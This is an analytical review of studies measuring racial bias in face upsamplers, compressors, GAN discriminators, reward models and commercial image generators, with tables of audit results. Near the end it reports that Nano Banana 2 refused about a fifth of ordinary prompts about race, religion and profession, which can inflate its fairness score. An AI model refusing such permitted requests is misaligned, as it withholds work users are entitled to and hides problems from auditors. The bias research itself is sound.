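When PULSE was trained on FairFace and given the same seven averages, it produced no faces labelled white, and almost all of its faces were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. A bias toward the majority group cannot explain this, because FairFace has a roughly even mix of groups and no majority. Either the generator did not reproduce that mix, or PULSE's search picked a narrow part of it.

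DDRM and posterior sampling came close to equal shares for most categories, but both produced few Black faces. The reported gaps suggest that Black faces made up about 5% of DDRM's output and perhaps 3% of posterior sampling's, where an equal share would be 14%.

The inputs may partly explain the result. Their 16 coloured pixels still record how light or dark a face is on average, although Laszkiewicz and colleagues call them uninformative about race. Averaging 200 photographs also evens out the lighting and removes the extremes, so the averaged image may look more like a medium-toned face than any real blurred photograph does. That would favour the categories PULSE produced over Black faces. Testing ordinary photographs shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels would show how much of the result depends on the averaging.

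pSp and fair-pSp always give the same face for the same input, so for them Laszkiewicz and colleagues added random noise to the averages. Balanced training improved fair-pSp, from 1.21 to 0.73, but made ordinary pSp slightly worse, from 2.20 to 2.57. They advise against relying on this version of the test, because nobody knows how much noise is appropriate.

No method passed the benchmark's statistical tests of fairness, even after balanced training, but the size of a discrepancy is a better guide to fairness than whether a test rejects perfect equality. The test multiplies the discrepancy by the number of faces, so with 1,400 faces any discrepancy above about 0.009 fails. An upsampler would fail if one category made up 18% of the output and the other six shared the rest equally. After balanced training, DDRM's discrepancy of 0.04 is a real departure from equal shares, but it is small compared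 with its 1.49 on skewed data.

Comparing race labels also misses some failures. Even the versions trained on FairFace blurred headscarves. Ohayon and colleagues object that counting label matches gives a near miss the same score as a blank picture. They also altered the inputs to the face restorer RestoreFormer++ so that it added wrinkles to faces. The parity measure did not detect the attack on non-Asian faces, because their ethnicity labels still matched.

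Laszkiewicz and colleagues partly answer the first objection with a softer score that compares the classifier's internal measurements of the two faces instead of its final labels. PULSE scored worst on it with both training sets, and posterior sampling scored best.

### Weak points in the benchmark

FairFace is more than four times the size of UnfairFace, so the balanced versions were trained on more photographs as well as a more even racial mix. A balanced subset of 20,000 photographs would have separated the effect of size from that of balance, but the benchmark did not include one.

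The size of the training set alone probably can't explain the results. UnfairFace contains roughly 16,000 white faces, nearly all the white faces in FairFace, and every method trained on it reconstructed white people better than other groups. A general shortage of photographs would not hurt the other groups in particular. The shared GAN's image quality also barely changed, with an FID of 5.89 on the small set and 5.61 on the large one. The main problem was therefore very likely the lack of minority faces in UnfairFace, although the benchmark can't show whether their small share or their small number mattered more.

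FairFace is balanced only by race. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) divides the dataset's 86,744 training photographs into 126 combinations of race, age and gender and finds that some combinations have more photographs than others. An upsampler trained on FairFace could still do badly on, say, older women of one race.

The classifier can also mislabel the reconstructions. If it mistakes one category for another more often than the reverse, even a perfectly proportional upsampler could fail the test. This error affects all ten versions, so it is unlikely to explain why DDRM's discrepancy fell from 1.49 to 0.04. It could easily explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.07, and the benchmark gives no reason to prefer DDRM to posterior sampling on balanced data.

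The output was also small, at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with up to 1,024 by 1,024 for the original PULSE. Laszkiewicz and colleagues had to retrain all the models because versions trained on the tidy portraits in FFHQ and CelebA did poorly on FairFace's varied poses. They mostly used settings that the models' developers had recommended for other data. The rankings may change at higher resolution or with better tuning.

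They found that the methods built on StyleGAN made better-looking pictures, while those from posterior sampling tended to be blurry. PULSE scored best for sharpness but, on balanced data, worst on every measure of fairness. A developer who chose an upsampler by how good its pictures look could easily pick the one that most often changes people's race.

### Faces in ten bytes

Compression raises a similar problem. A compressor turns a photograph into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. If the code is too short to describe the face, the decoder has to fill in the rest. Laszkiewicz and colleagues point out that parity is the more natural standard here, because people who decompress a photograph expect to get the same face back.

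Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine neural compressors, which learn from photographs how to encode and decode them. Training minimises this sum:

distortion + λ × bitrate

Distortion is how much the rebuilt picture differs from the original, bitrate is the length of the code per pixel, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for a shorter code.

At the lowest bitrates, around 0.02 bits per pixel, each 64-by-64-pixel face took up about 82 bits. That is about ten bytes, less than the twelve needed to store the name "Barack Obama" as plain text.

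Qiu and colleagues compared the effects across racial groups using Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Other researchers had labelled its photographs for skin type, eye type, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier for each feature and measured how often it still gave the right label after compression. They defined bias as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

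All nine compressors lightened African faces as the bitrate fell, and changed faces from the other groups less. The skin-type classifier's accuracy dropped sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the rest. Asian faces lost their eye shape more often than other faces did, and African faces more often lost their hair type. There was little disparity in noses, lips and hair colour.

The problem did not show up in two of the usual quality scores, which compare pixels and local structure and were nearly identical for all four groups. They add up differences over the whole picture, and at these bitrates every face loses a lot of detail, so a change in skin tone probably adds little to the total. A company that checked these scores separately for each race could still conclude that its compressor treated everyone alike.

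The effect again depended on the method, and no architecture was the fairest overall. The diffusion-based compressors had the largest disparity in skin type and the smallest in eye type. The GAN-based compressor showed the opposite pattern.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 100 online participants to label the skin type of 60 African faces and 100 to label versions of the same faces compressed to about 0.02 bits per pixel. People's ability to identify the original skin type fell by 32% with compression. This confirms that people can see the lightening, but not the disparity between groups, because nobody labelled faces from the other three groups.

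### Did balanced training remove the disparity?

Qiu and colleagues trained the compressors on CelebA, which is more than 70% white by their account, and on two racially balanced sets, FairFace and FaceARG (over 175,000 photographs in four groups). For the Joint compressor, training on FaceARG reduced the disparity in skin type at moderate bitrates, but the benefit disappeared below about 0.1 bits per pixel. Training on FairFace did not reduce the disparity and sometimes increased it. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2024) had tested five compressors in an earlier workshop paper, also called *Gone with the Bits*, and concluded that balanced data did not help.

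They suggest that FairFace's varied poses make its faces harder to compress, and that features may be unevenly spread within each race. The number of racial categories may matter as well, because a dataset balanced by race can still be heavily skewed by skin tone. In Racial Faces in the Wild, African people mostly have skin of types 5 and 6, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale, while the other three groups mostly have types 2 to 4. A set with equal shares of those four groups is therefore about three-quarters lighter-skinned. Only one of FairFace's seven categories is Black, so with equal shares Black people make up about 14% of the photographs, compared with about 25% in FaceARG.

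Two further experiments support this explanation. When Qiu and colleagues trained compressors only on FaceARG's African faces, one, GaussianMix-Attn, improved, but most of the others hardly changed. The researchers think the compressors were still biased towards the most common skin type within the group, which made some of the darkest faces lighter. FaceARG has no skin-type labels, but among the African faces in Racial Faces in the Wild, 58% have type 5 skin and 39% type 6. If the researchers are right, some type 5 faces might come out slightly darker, which is worth checking.

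They then trained GaussianMix-Attn only on African faces with type 6 skin. Its pictures matched the originals much better, and the skin-type classifier's accuracy rose. This is the strongest sign in the study that the mix of skin tones in the training data causes lightening. But the type 6 faces came from Racial Faces in the Wild, the same collection as the test photographs, so the improvement may partly reflect similar cameras and poses. A compressor that works for only one skin type is also no use to a company that doesn't know in advance whom its users will photograph.

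Even after this training, the classifier labelled 30% of the type 6 faces as type 3. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues blurred original photographs without compressing them. More than 30% of the African faces then switched to type 3, while in the other groups no more than 6% switched to a type rare for their group. Many compressors blur faces at low bitrates, so part of the measured disparity comes from the classifier, not the compressor. In the labelling test, people's accuracy also fell less than the classifier's. The compressors do lighten faces, but figures based on the classifier exaggerate the effect.

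### Compressors that never saw a face

Engineers designed older formats such as JPEG by hand, without training them on photographs, so these formats cannot inherit a racial imbalance from a training set. They can still affect groups differently. Yucer Tektas found that ordinary lossy compression harmed face recognition more for people with some features, including darker skin, by up to 34.55%.

In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) ran a larger comparison for Innovatrics, a biometrics company. They compressed face images to fit in 1,024 bytes, as a barcode on an identity document might require, and tested whether recognition software could still match them to the right person. The table gives equal-error rates for the weakest of their four main recognition models. The equal-error rate is the error rate when the software is set to wrongly accept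 and wrongly reject people equally often.

| Compression | White | Black | Gap in points | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 0.98% | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| WebP | 0.48% | 1.42% | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| JPEG | 0.86% | 2.30% | 1.44 | 2.7 |
| JPEG 2000 | 5.19% | 9.85% | 4.66 | 1.9 |

JPEG 2000 is by far the least fair format by Hurtik and Sochor's measure, the percentage-point gap between Black and white people's error rates. But it also multiplied white people's error rate by more than 18 and Black people's by 10, so the ratio between the two rates shrank. A Black traveller would care more about the gap, since it means nearly five additional errors per hundred attempts. Hurtik and Sochor limit their conclusion to colour images because JPEG 2000 did much better in greyscale with different settings.

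At 512 bytes, the gap between ethnic groups rose to between 8 and 12 points for JPEG. For the better version of Innovatrics' neural compressor, it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 points on the three recognition models independent of its training. These results do not contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, because 512 bytes at the resolution Hurtik and Sochor used is about 0.33 bits per pixel, some 16 times the lowest bitrate Qiu and colleagues tested. In addition, software may still recognise a person whose skin a compressor has lightened.

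JPEG 2000 is not trained on data, so the compressor's training data cannot explain its gap. The recognition software is trained on faces, however, and it already made 3.5 times as many errors on Black people when the images were uncompressed.

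## Tests inside trained models

Retraining a generator is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company keeps its training photographs private. They can still change part of a finished model, or record the numbers inside it, and see what happens to the faces. PULSE's developers tried this on their own system after its image of Obama as a white man spread.

### PULSE's developers test their search

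Menon and colleagues looked for three ways in which PULSE could have added to StyleGAN's bias. One was that PULSE searches only the inputs on a single sphere, so it would miss people of colour if StyleGAN generates them mainly from random inputs unusually close to zero or far from it. They tried spheres of different radii and saw no effect. Another was that the search might keep missing faces that StyleGAN can make, in which case enough random restarts should find some. Restarting made no apparent difference either. They published no figures for these two tests.

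The first public version of PULSE returned a face even when its search had failed to match the input, so failed searches might have produced some of the white faces. To check, its developers took 100 FairFace photographs from each racial category, ran PULSE five times on each photograph at 64-fold enlargement, and published how often it found a match.

| Group | Runs that found a matching face |
|---|---|
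| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 90.2% |

These rates measure how often PULSE found a match, not how often it preserved a person's race. FairFace supplied only the test pictures, and the generator was the same StyleGAN as before, with no retraining.

With 100 photographs per group, the 4.2-point gap between Black and white people could easily be due to chance. White people also had the second-lowest rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that PULSE whitened faces because it could find matches only for white people. Menon and colleagues reasonably concluded that failed searches were not the main cause.

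The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN's prior. They cited Salminen and colleagues, who found that its output was 72.6% white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. With this prior, even a method that sampled matching faces in exact proportion to how often StyleGAN generates them would return a white face more often than a Black one, unless the input was at least seven times as typical of Black faces as of white ones.

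But the tests don't rule out the search as a cause of the bias. Changing the radius moves the search toward or away from the centre, but a group's faces could occupy a small patch of the sphere that is hard to find at any radius. Random starting points probably correspond mostly to white faces, because most of StyleGAN's faces are white. If the search tends to stop at a match near its starting point, restarting it from another random point will repeat the same bias. Jalal and colleagues later found that PULSE turned most of the cat images a generator had made into dogs, so a search like this can distort the output even when the generator can make the right picture.

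The tests also can't show whether the prior came from the photographs, the network's design or its training, because Menon and colleagues used only one trained generator.

### The StyleGAN3 discriminator

GAN training also produces a discriminator, which is not needed once the generator is trained. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied the discriminator that NVIDIA released with StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ.

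They first used it to score the FFHQ photographs. All of these are real, but the scores varied with people's appearance. Three hundred raters labeled a random sample of the faces. Among the 100 that scored highest, they labeled 74% white and none Black. Among the 100 that scored lowest, Black people were the largest group. Scores rose steadily with the brightness of the picture and with lighter skin.

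They then collected new photographs of Black, white and Asian men and women through Google Image Search and had online workers label them, which produced 1,043 labelled images. White men with short hair scored highest. Men of every race scored lower with long hair, though the drop was smallest for Asian men, and long-haired Black men scored lowest of all. Among women, hair length mattered only for Black women, who scored lower when their hair was long. One of the searches was for Black men with locs, so the result for long-haired Black men may partly reflect that hairstyle.

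Race, skin tone and brightness overlap, so Grissom and colleagues used Bayesian regression to estimate a range of plausible values for each trait's separate effect. Dark skin and long hair lowered the score most. Femininity and features that raters judged European raised it, while masculinity made little difference. In another regression, on each picture's average colours, red raised the score strongly, blue raised it less, and green lowered it. Brightness alone would not produce this pattern. Green makes up more than 70% of the standard luminance formula, so it would have had the largest positive effect if the score depended only on brightness.

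Colour still mattered a great deal. In a decision tree built from equal numbers of each race and gender, redness was the first trait that separated high scores from low ones. Rated skin tone appeared only at the fourth level.

Grissom and colleagues argue that the discriminator does more than reflect the mix in FFHQ. Very bright pictures and reddish colours are uncommon there but score highly, and pink hair appears in many of the top 100 pictures. This argument assumes that a discriminator which simply reflected its data would give common things high scores. In theory, it would not. The paper that introduced GANs proves that, for any given generator, the ideal discriminator gives an image x this score:

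D(x) = p_photos(x) / (p_photos(x) + p_generated(x))

The two p terms are how common the image is among the photographs and among the generated faces. A kind of face scores 0.5 whether it makes up 4% or 70% of both, so rarity alone does not lower the score. If Black faces made up 4% of the photographs but 6% of the generated faces, they would score 0.4. The low scores could therefore mean that the generator was making too many dark-skinned faces when training stopped, or that the discriminator was far from ideal. Grissom and colleagues scored only photographs, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

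### From a biased score to a whiter face

If lightening a generated face raises its discriminator score, training will push the generator toward lighter faces. Grissom and colleagues state that a biased discriminator will make the generator biased too, but they did not test this.

The discriminator also keeps learning. Once light-skinned faces are more common among the fakes than among the real images, light skin becomes a sign of a fake, and the discriminator should score light-skinned faces lower. This feedback may be why Maluleke and colleagues found about the same share of Black faces in FFHQ and in the output of a StyleGAN2 trained on it, even though StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 use the same discriminator design.

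A scorer that stays fixed provides no such feedback. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied reward models, which predict how good a picture looks or how well it fits a prompt. Developers use them to fine-tune generators, filter training data and choose the best of several pictures. The researchers kept three text-to-image generators unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise ε to get the highest reward R:

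ε* = argmax R(G(ε, prompt), prompt)

The researchers began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then raised the picture's score step by step. On average, 89.2% of non-white faces became white with a reward model called HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Faces that started out white overwhelmingly stayed white. When they lowered the score instead, non-white faces tended to stay non-white, so the whitening was probably more than a drift back to each generator's usual output.

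The race labels are not fully independent of the reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues assigned race by using CLIP to compare each face with portraits of people who had stated their own race, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Raising the HPS score might therefore have changed some labels without changing the faces' apparent race much. This problem should be worst when raising the CLIP score, but CLIP had the smallest effect of the three reward models.

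They also scored sets of similar portraits that differed mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even for prompts with words such as "dishonest". For these reward models, researchers have therefore observed both the biased scores and the effect of those scores on generated faces. It is unknown whether StyleGAN3's discriminator had a similar effect because, unlike these reward models, the discriminator changed throughout training.

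### Lighting estimates that depend on skin colour

Zeng and Kalantari (2024), in *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias*, went further by finding a suspected cause, changing it and retraining the model. They studied NeRFFaceLighting, a GAN that makes three-dimensional faces whose lighting a user can change. It produces each picture by multiplying two parts:

picture = albedo × shading

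Albedo is the skin's own colour, and shading is the effect of the light. Changing the light should not change the albedo, but when the lighting came from a photograph of a dark-skinned person, the model gave fair-skinned faces dark skin. Its albedos were also too light.

The problem came from the lighting information given to one of its discriminators. With each training photograph, this discriminator receives nine numbers describing the lighting, which a separate program estimates from the picture. Because skin colour and brightness are hard to tell apart in a photograph, these programs tend to estimate lighter skin and dimmer light.

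Zeng and Kalantari took 100 FFHQ photographs from each of four skin-tone categories and plotted estimates of the lighting in each photograph. The estimates for dark-skinned people formed a separate cluster, and a second estimation program gave the same result. The discriminator could therefore learn to associate certain lighting values with dark skin and penalise generated faces that broke this pattern. The generator could avoid the penalty by darkening faces through the shading, so training put little pressure on it to produce dark albedos.

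To break the link, they divided the nine numbers by the first, which measures overall brightness. They then adjusted the other eight so that their average and spread were the same for dark-skinned people as for everyone else. After retraining, they compared the skin tones of the albedos with those of faces from EG3D, the generator NeRFFaceLighting builds on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.0043 to 0.0029. Correcting for brightness alone lowered it only to 0.0040, so most of the improvement came from adjusting the other eight numbers.

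CLIP sorted the photographs by skin tone, which weakens the cluster as evidence. If it classified some dimly lit people as dark-skinned, that error alone would make the "dark" group's lighting look different. The improvement after retraining is better evidence that the lighting estimates contributed, although two thirds of the mismatch remained. The method also can't correct any bias that EG3D already had.

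This cause doesn't fit neatly on either side of the 2020 dispute. The problem was in the data, specifically the lighting estimates attached to the photographs, so counting dark-skinned people in FFHQ would not have revealed it. Similarly, in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, more records of women could not help because the ratings were unfair.

### Looking for race inside diffusion models

Diffusion models don't use a discriminator in training, so researchers look for race in their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as short hair or a moustache. The team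 identified the features that most affected a race classifier's output and strengthened or weakened them.

For a model trained on CelebA-HQ, the distance between the output's racial mix and an equal mix of white, Black, Asian and Indian faces fell from 0.718 to 0.447. If the three smaller groups were equal in size, the largest group would have shrunk from about 87% of the faces to 64%. For Stable Diffusion, the distance fell from 0.558 to 0.401, equivalent to a drop from about 73% to 60%.

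The features therefore influence race, but the method worked far better on gender, where it almost removed the imbalance in the CelebA-HQ model. For race, cruder methods that shift all the activations at once did better on both models, reaching 0.317 on the CelebA-HQ model and 0.175 on Stable Diffusion. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify precisely. Some traits may be spread more widely through a network than others. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports that gender bias in CLIP's image encoder is concentrated in a few components, while age bias has no such clear location.

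Turning a feature down shows what it does, but not why training produced it. Suppose one model learned from photographs that were 90% white, and another trained on balanced photographs but lost many of the rarer faces during training. Both could develop the same feature for white faces in the same layer, and turning it down would make both models' output more diverse. More diverse photographs would address the cause only in the first model. Roos and colleagues also point out that such studies treat the strength of a bias as fixed, although it can change with the settings used to generate the picture.

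In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the layers that most affect race and gender in two newer models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They ran each model twice from the same noise, with prompts that differed in race or gender. They then copied one layer's output from the first run into the second and measured how much closer the second picture came to the first. A few layers produced most of the effect. The early ones shaped the structure of the picture, the middle ones drew on the prompt, and the late ones spread the result across the image.

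This test traces how a model processes a race stated in the prompt, but a model may determine race differently when the prompt says only "a doctor". Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that adjusting the same layers for occupation prompts made the people in the pictures more diverse.

Other studies test whether the bias starts in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, or in the denoiser, which removes the noise. *LightFair* (2025) attributes bias to both parts of Stable Diffusion, though it analyzes gender, not race. The encoder places "CEO" closer to pictures of men and "nurse" closer to pictures of women, and the gap between the sexes appears wider after denoising. But the paper measures the gap before denoising between pieces of text and the gap afterward between images. The two scales may not match, so the comparison is weak evidence that the denoiser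 amplifies the bias.

*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) argues that the encoder and denoiser represent concepts in closely linked ways, so correcting only one makes the pictures less coherent. If so, there may be no single answer to which part contains the bias, just as there may be none to what percentage of the bias comes from the data.

Researchers also disagree about when these traits appear. *LightFair* argues that they emerge late, along with fine detail. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked pictures of "an Iranian person" in FLUX.1 and found that age and beards took shape in the first three steps and gender at the seventh, with little change after the twentieth. Neither result shows when race itself appears. Overall skin colour probably appears early, because it is a coarse property of a picture.

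Some evidence from inside models is easy to overinterpret. *BiasMap* (2025) examined Stable Diffusion's attention maps, which show where in a picture each concept has its effect. Demographic and occupational concepts overlapped even when the prompt mentioned neither race nor gender, and the paper treats this overlap as bias that tests of the output would miss. But some overlap is inevitable, because a doctor's face and white coat belong to the same person.

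In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether StyleGAN had lost the ability to generate Black faces or PULSE had failed to select them. In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a similar question by searching diffusion models for features that are distinctive but seldom active. Using the prompt "a photo of a doctor" in FLUX.1-schnell, they found a feature for female doctors with curly or Afro-textured hair. The rare attributes they found for that prompt appeared in 11% of its images on average. When they added such attributes to the prompts of two other models, the attributes appeared more evenly. A model can therefore still be able to generate a kind of person that it seldom generates.

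The method also found doctors in framed portraits, so a rare attribute isn't necessarily a sign of unfairness. It finds only what a model draws at least occasionally, so it may miss minorities that the model never learned to represent, as Sreelatha and colleagues acknowledge.

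## Audits of released text-to-image systems

Many of the most widely used image generators are closed, so outsiders can't retrain them or adjust their layers. They can still send prompts and count the people in the pictures. An audit of this kind usually has four steps:

1. Write a neutral prompt, one that doesn't mention race, such as "a person" or "a lawyer".
2. Send it many times, because each run gives a different face.
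3. Have a classifier or annotators assign each face a perceived race.
4. Compare the resulting shares with a reference distribution, such as census figures.

The number of pictures generated per prompt limits what an audit can detect. If 30 pictures include no Black faces, the true share could still be almost 10%. If 1,000 pictures include none, it is very unlikely to be above 0.3%.

Two studies from 2023 shaped how these audits are done. Bianchi and colleagues ran 10 prompts 100 times each, and Luccioni and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, ran 146 prompts 30 times each, according to a table in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Both studies compared the people shown in various jobs with official statistics. A survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham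 and colleagues, 2026), reports that Bianchi and colleagues got dark-skinned faces from the prompt "a person stealing". Generators that drew too few people of colour in high-status jobs could therefore also draw too many of them as criminals.

### Four ways to ask for a person

In January 2026, Balestri tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He sent each prompt to each model 400 times, producing 3,200 images. DeepFace classed about 96% of the Gemini faces and 97% of the GPT Image faces as white.

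DeepFace classified 42 of Google's 1,600 faces as Latino, 23 as Middle Eastern and none as Black or Asian. Among OpenAI's faces, it classified 38 as Black, six as Asian and six as Latino. The absence of Black faces from Google's output is a robust result, because if 1% of the faces had been Black, even a classifier that missed half of them would almost certainly have found some.

The 96% figure for white faces is less certain. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Google's faces measured as type III or darker on the Fitzpatrick scale, compared with 6% of OpenAI's. Many white people have type III skin, but some of these faces might have looked Latino or Middle Eastern to a human annotator.

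The two models differed far more on gender. Google's drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. OpenAI's results also depended on the wording of the prompt, with men drawn 99% of the time for "a human being" but 28% for "someone". Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male bias in its training data. If so, the correction did little to reduce racial bias. He could not test this explanation because he saw only the finished images.

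### Chinese models and disgusted faces

Wei and colleagues audited eight open models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They used the prompt "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", both alone and with each of six emotions added. They collected 1,000 faces for each model and prompt, 56,000 in total. The table shows the results for the prompt without an emotion. The last column gives the share of faces that would be young Black women (under 40) if age, gender and race were unrelated in each model's output.

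| Model | Origin | Black | Female | Young Black women | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 8.8% | 36.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Proteus | Western | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 13.9% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| SANA | Western | 0% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | Chinese | 0.1% | 82.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 20.1% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
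| Kolors | Chinese | 0.3% | 46.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 20.0% | 47.2% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

Most of the Chinese models generated a far larger share of white faces than the world population has, and for Kolors the share was above 80%. Hunyuan was the exception, with roughly 90% Asian faces. Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 all generated more white faces from Chinese prompts than from English ones. *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of pictures of people at work, also found a stronger bias toward white faces with German prompts than with English ones. A shift toward white faces might fit Germany's population, but not China's.

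Wei and colleagues conclude that a model's region of origin matters less than its individual design. They averaged the four models in each group and found that the two averages differed much less than individual models within a group did. Averaging smooths out extremes, so this comparison favours their conclusion. But the individual results in their table also support it, since the Black share ranges from 0% to 14% among the Western models and from 0.1% to 20% among the Chinese ones.

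Wei and colleagues also argue that FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image generate even fewer young Black women than the models' separate totals for young, Black and female faces would predict. A count by race alone would miss this kind of shortfall. The evidence is convincing for Stable Diffusion, which generated six such faces when about 23 would be expected. The shortfalls for FLUX (19 against 25) and Qwen-Image (17 against 21) could be due to chance. Wan2.1 has a clearer shortfall than either (64 against 93), although Wei and colleagues single it out as the only model that generated more young Black women than the world population would predict.

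Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the racial mix of the faces as well as their expressions. Across the eight models, "disgusted" raised the average white share from 49% to 81% and cut the average Asian share from 26% to 2%. That 2% average means that Hunyuan, the Chinese model whose output came closest to China's population, drew Asian people at most about 17% of the time, down from 90%. FairFace rarely confused Asian and white faces in tests with the same emotions, so classifier error can't explain the change.

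### Jobs, cities and surnames

Mucher and colleagues wanted prompts that they could compare individually with official statistics. They borrowed the idea of a proxy from US discrimination law, where courts accept evidence about names or neighbourhoods that correlate with race. They wrote 150 prompts, 50 each describing a person by job, place or surname. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of three models, Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the resulting 45,000 pictures by race.

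For each prompt, they measured the total variation distance between the model's output and the census figures:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the output − share in the census|

A distance of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 faces would have to change category to match the census. Even if a model's 100 pictures were a random sample of the overall US population, it would score about 0.06 by chance.

| Model | Average distance from the census | Main departures |
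|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | Too many white faces, too few Black ones |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | Too many white faces, fewest Black ones |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | Too few white, Black and Hispanic faces, too many Asian ones |

Flux and Imagen are almost tied, but their output differs. Only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 faces, about 1%, were classified as Black. Imagen generated too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. For example, it generated far too many white people when prompted for people from Baltimore.

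All three models did well with surnames that point to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim (distance below 0.1), but badly with surnames common among Black Americans, such as Charles. Models apparently learn the link between a name and a country more easily than the link between an English-sounding name and Black Americans.

Mucher and colleagues chose jobs, places and surnames with high shares of each racial group, so a model that defaults to white faces had many chances to fail. The averages therefore don't describe ordinary use. The classifier also adds some uncertainty. It agreed with two human raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it labelled some faces Hispanic that the humans considered white.

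Stable Diffusion's output was furthest from the census figures but had the widest range of skin tones. Its Black faces had an average lightness (L*) of 31.5, compared with 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that lighting can distort these measurements, but such a large gap suggests that Flux and Imagen also give the Black people they do include lighter skin.

### Where the audits disagree

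The audits' results differ most for Stable Diffusion. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of it on job prompts and found that white faces were the largest group in every one. The averages for the other groups imply that about 59% of the faces were white. The white share rose slightly from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium. *BAFIS* also found a bias toward white faces in version 3 Medium. But Mucher and colleagues found that version 3.5 Large Turbo generated a smaller share of white people than in the census figures, and that it generated Asian people even for prompts such as "a CEO".

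The models, prompts and classifiers all differed, so any of them could explain the different results. The best clue comes from Flux Schnell, which both teams tested. Wei and colleagues used a plain prompt and the FairFace classifier, while Mucher and colleagues used proxies and Gemini. Both found too few Black faces, without the surplus of Asian faces that Stable Diffusion produced. Because the result for Flux held up under both methods, a real difference between versions of Stable Diffusion is more plausible. Running Mucher's prompts on version 3.5 Medium would test this directly.

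The findings on gender also conflict. *BiasIG* (2026) compared eight models and found that the modern ones were fairly balanced by sex but did badly on racial diversity, while Balestri and Wei found extreme gender imbalances in most of the models they tested. Averaging over many prompts may explain part of the difference. A model that draws only men for half of the prompts and only women for the other half is balanced overall, even though its output for each prompt is not. The same could happen with race, so auditors should report the results for each prompt as well as the average.

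### The newest models

Companies replace image models within months, and more recent audits cover the successors of the two models Balestri tested. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) sent 1,831 neutral prompts to four models and had another AI model rate the pictures from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped they were. GPT Image 2 scored worst, at 3.49, although it followed the prompts most accurately. Qwen-Image scored 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored best, at 3.16.

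Google's lead may not be real, because Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession, and the score covers only the images it did return. If the missing images had averaged more than 3.42, Nano Banana 2 would have scored worse than Stable Diffusion 3. An audit that ignores refusals can therefore give a company a better score for blocking the prompts that reveal a problem.

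In the widest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. The prompts named 14 racial, ethnic and national groups but didn't mention looks. Software that predicts attractiveness ratings gave white faces the highest average score and Nigerian faces the lowest.

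Such software could be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. One of the two main programs put white people 0.23 standard deviations above Black people in the photographs, but 0.61 above them in the generated pictures. With the other program, the gap was 0.38 in the photographs and 0.74 in the generated pictures. A constant bias in the software would affect both kinds of picture equally, so it can't explain the increase. Audits that count faces by race could use the same check by running their classifier on photographs with known labels.

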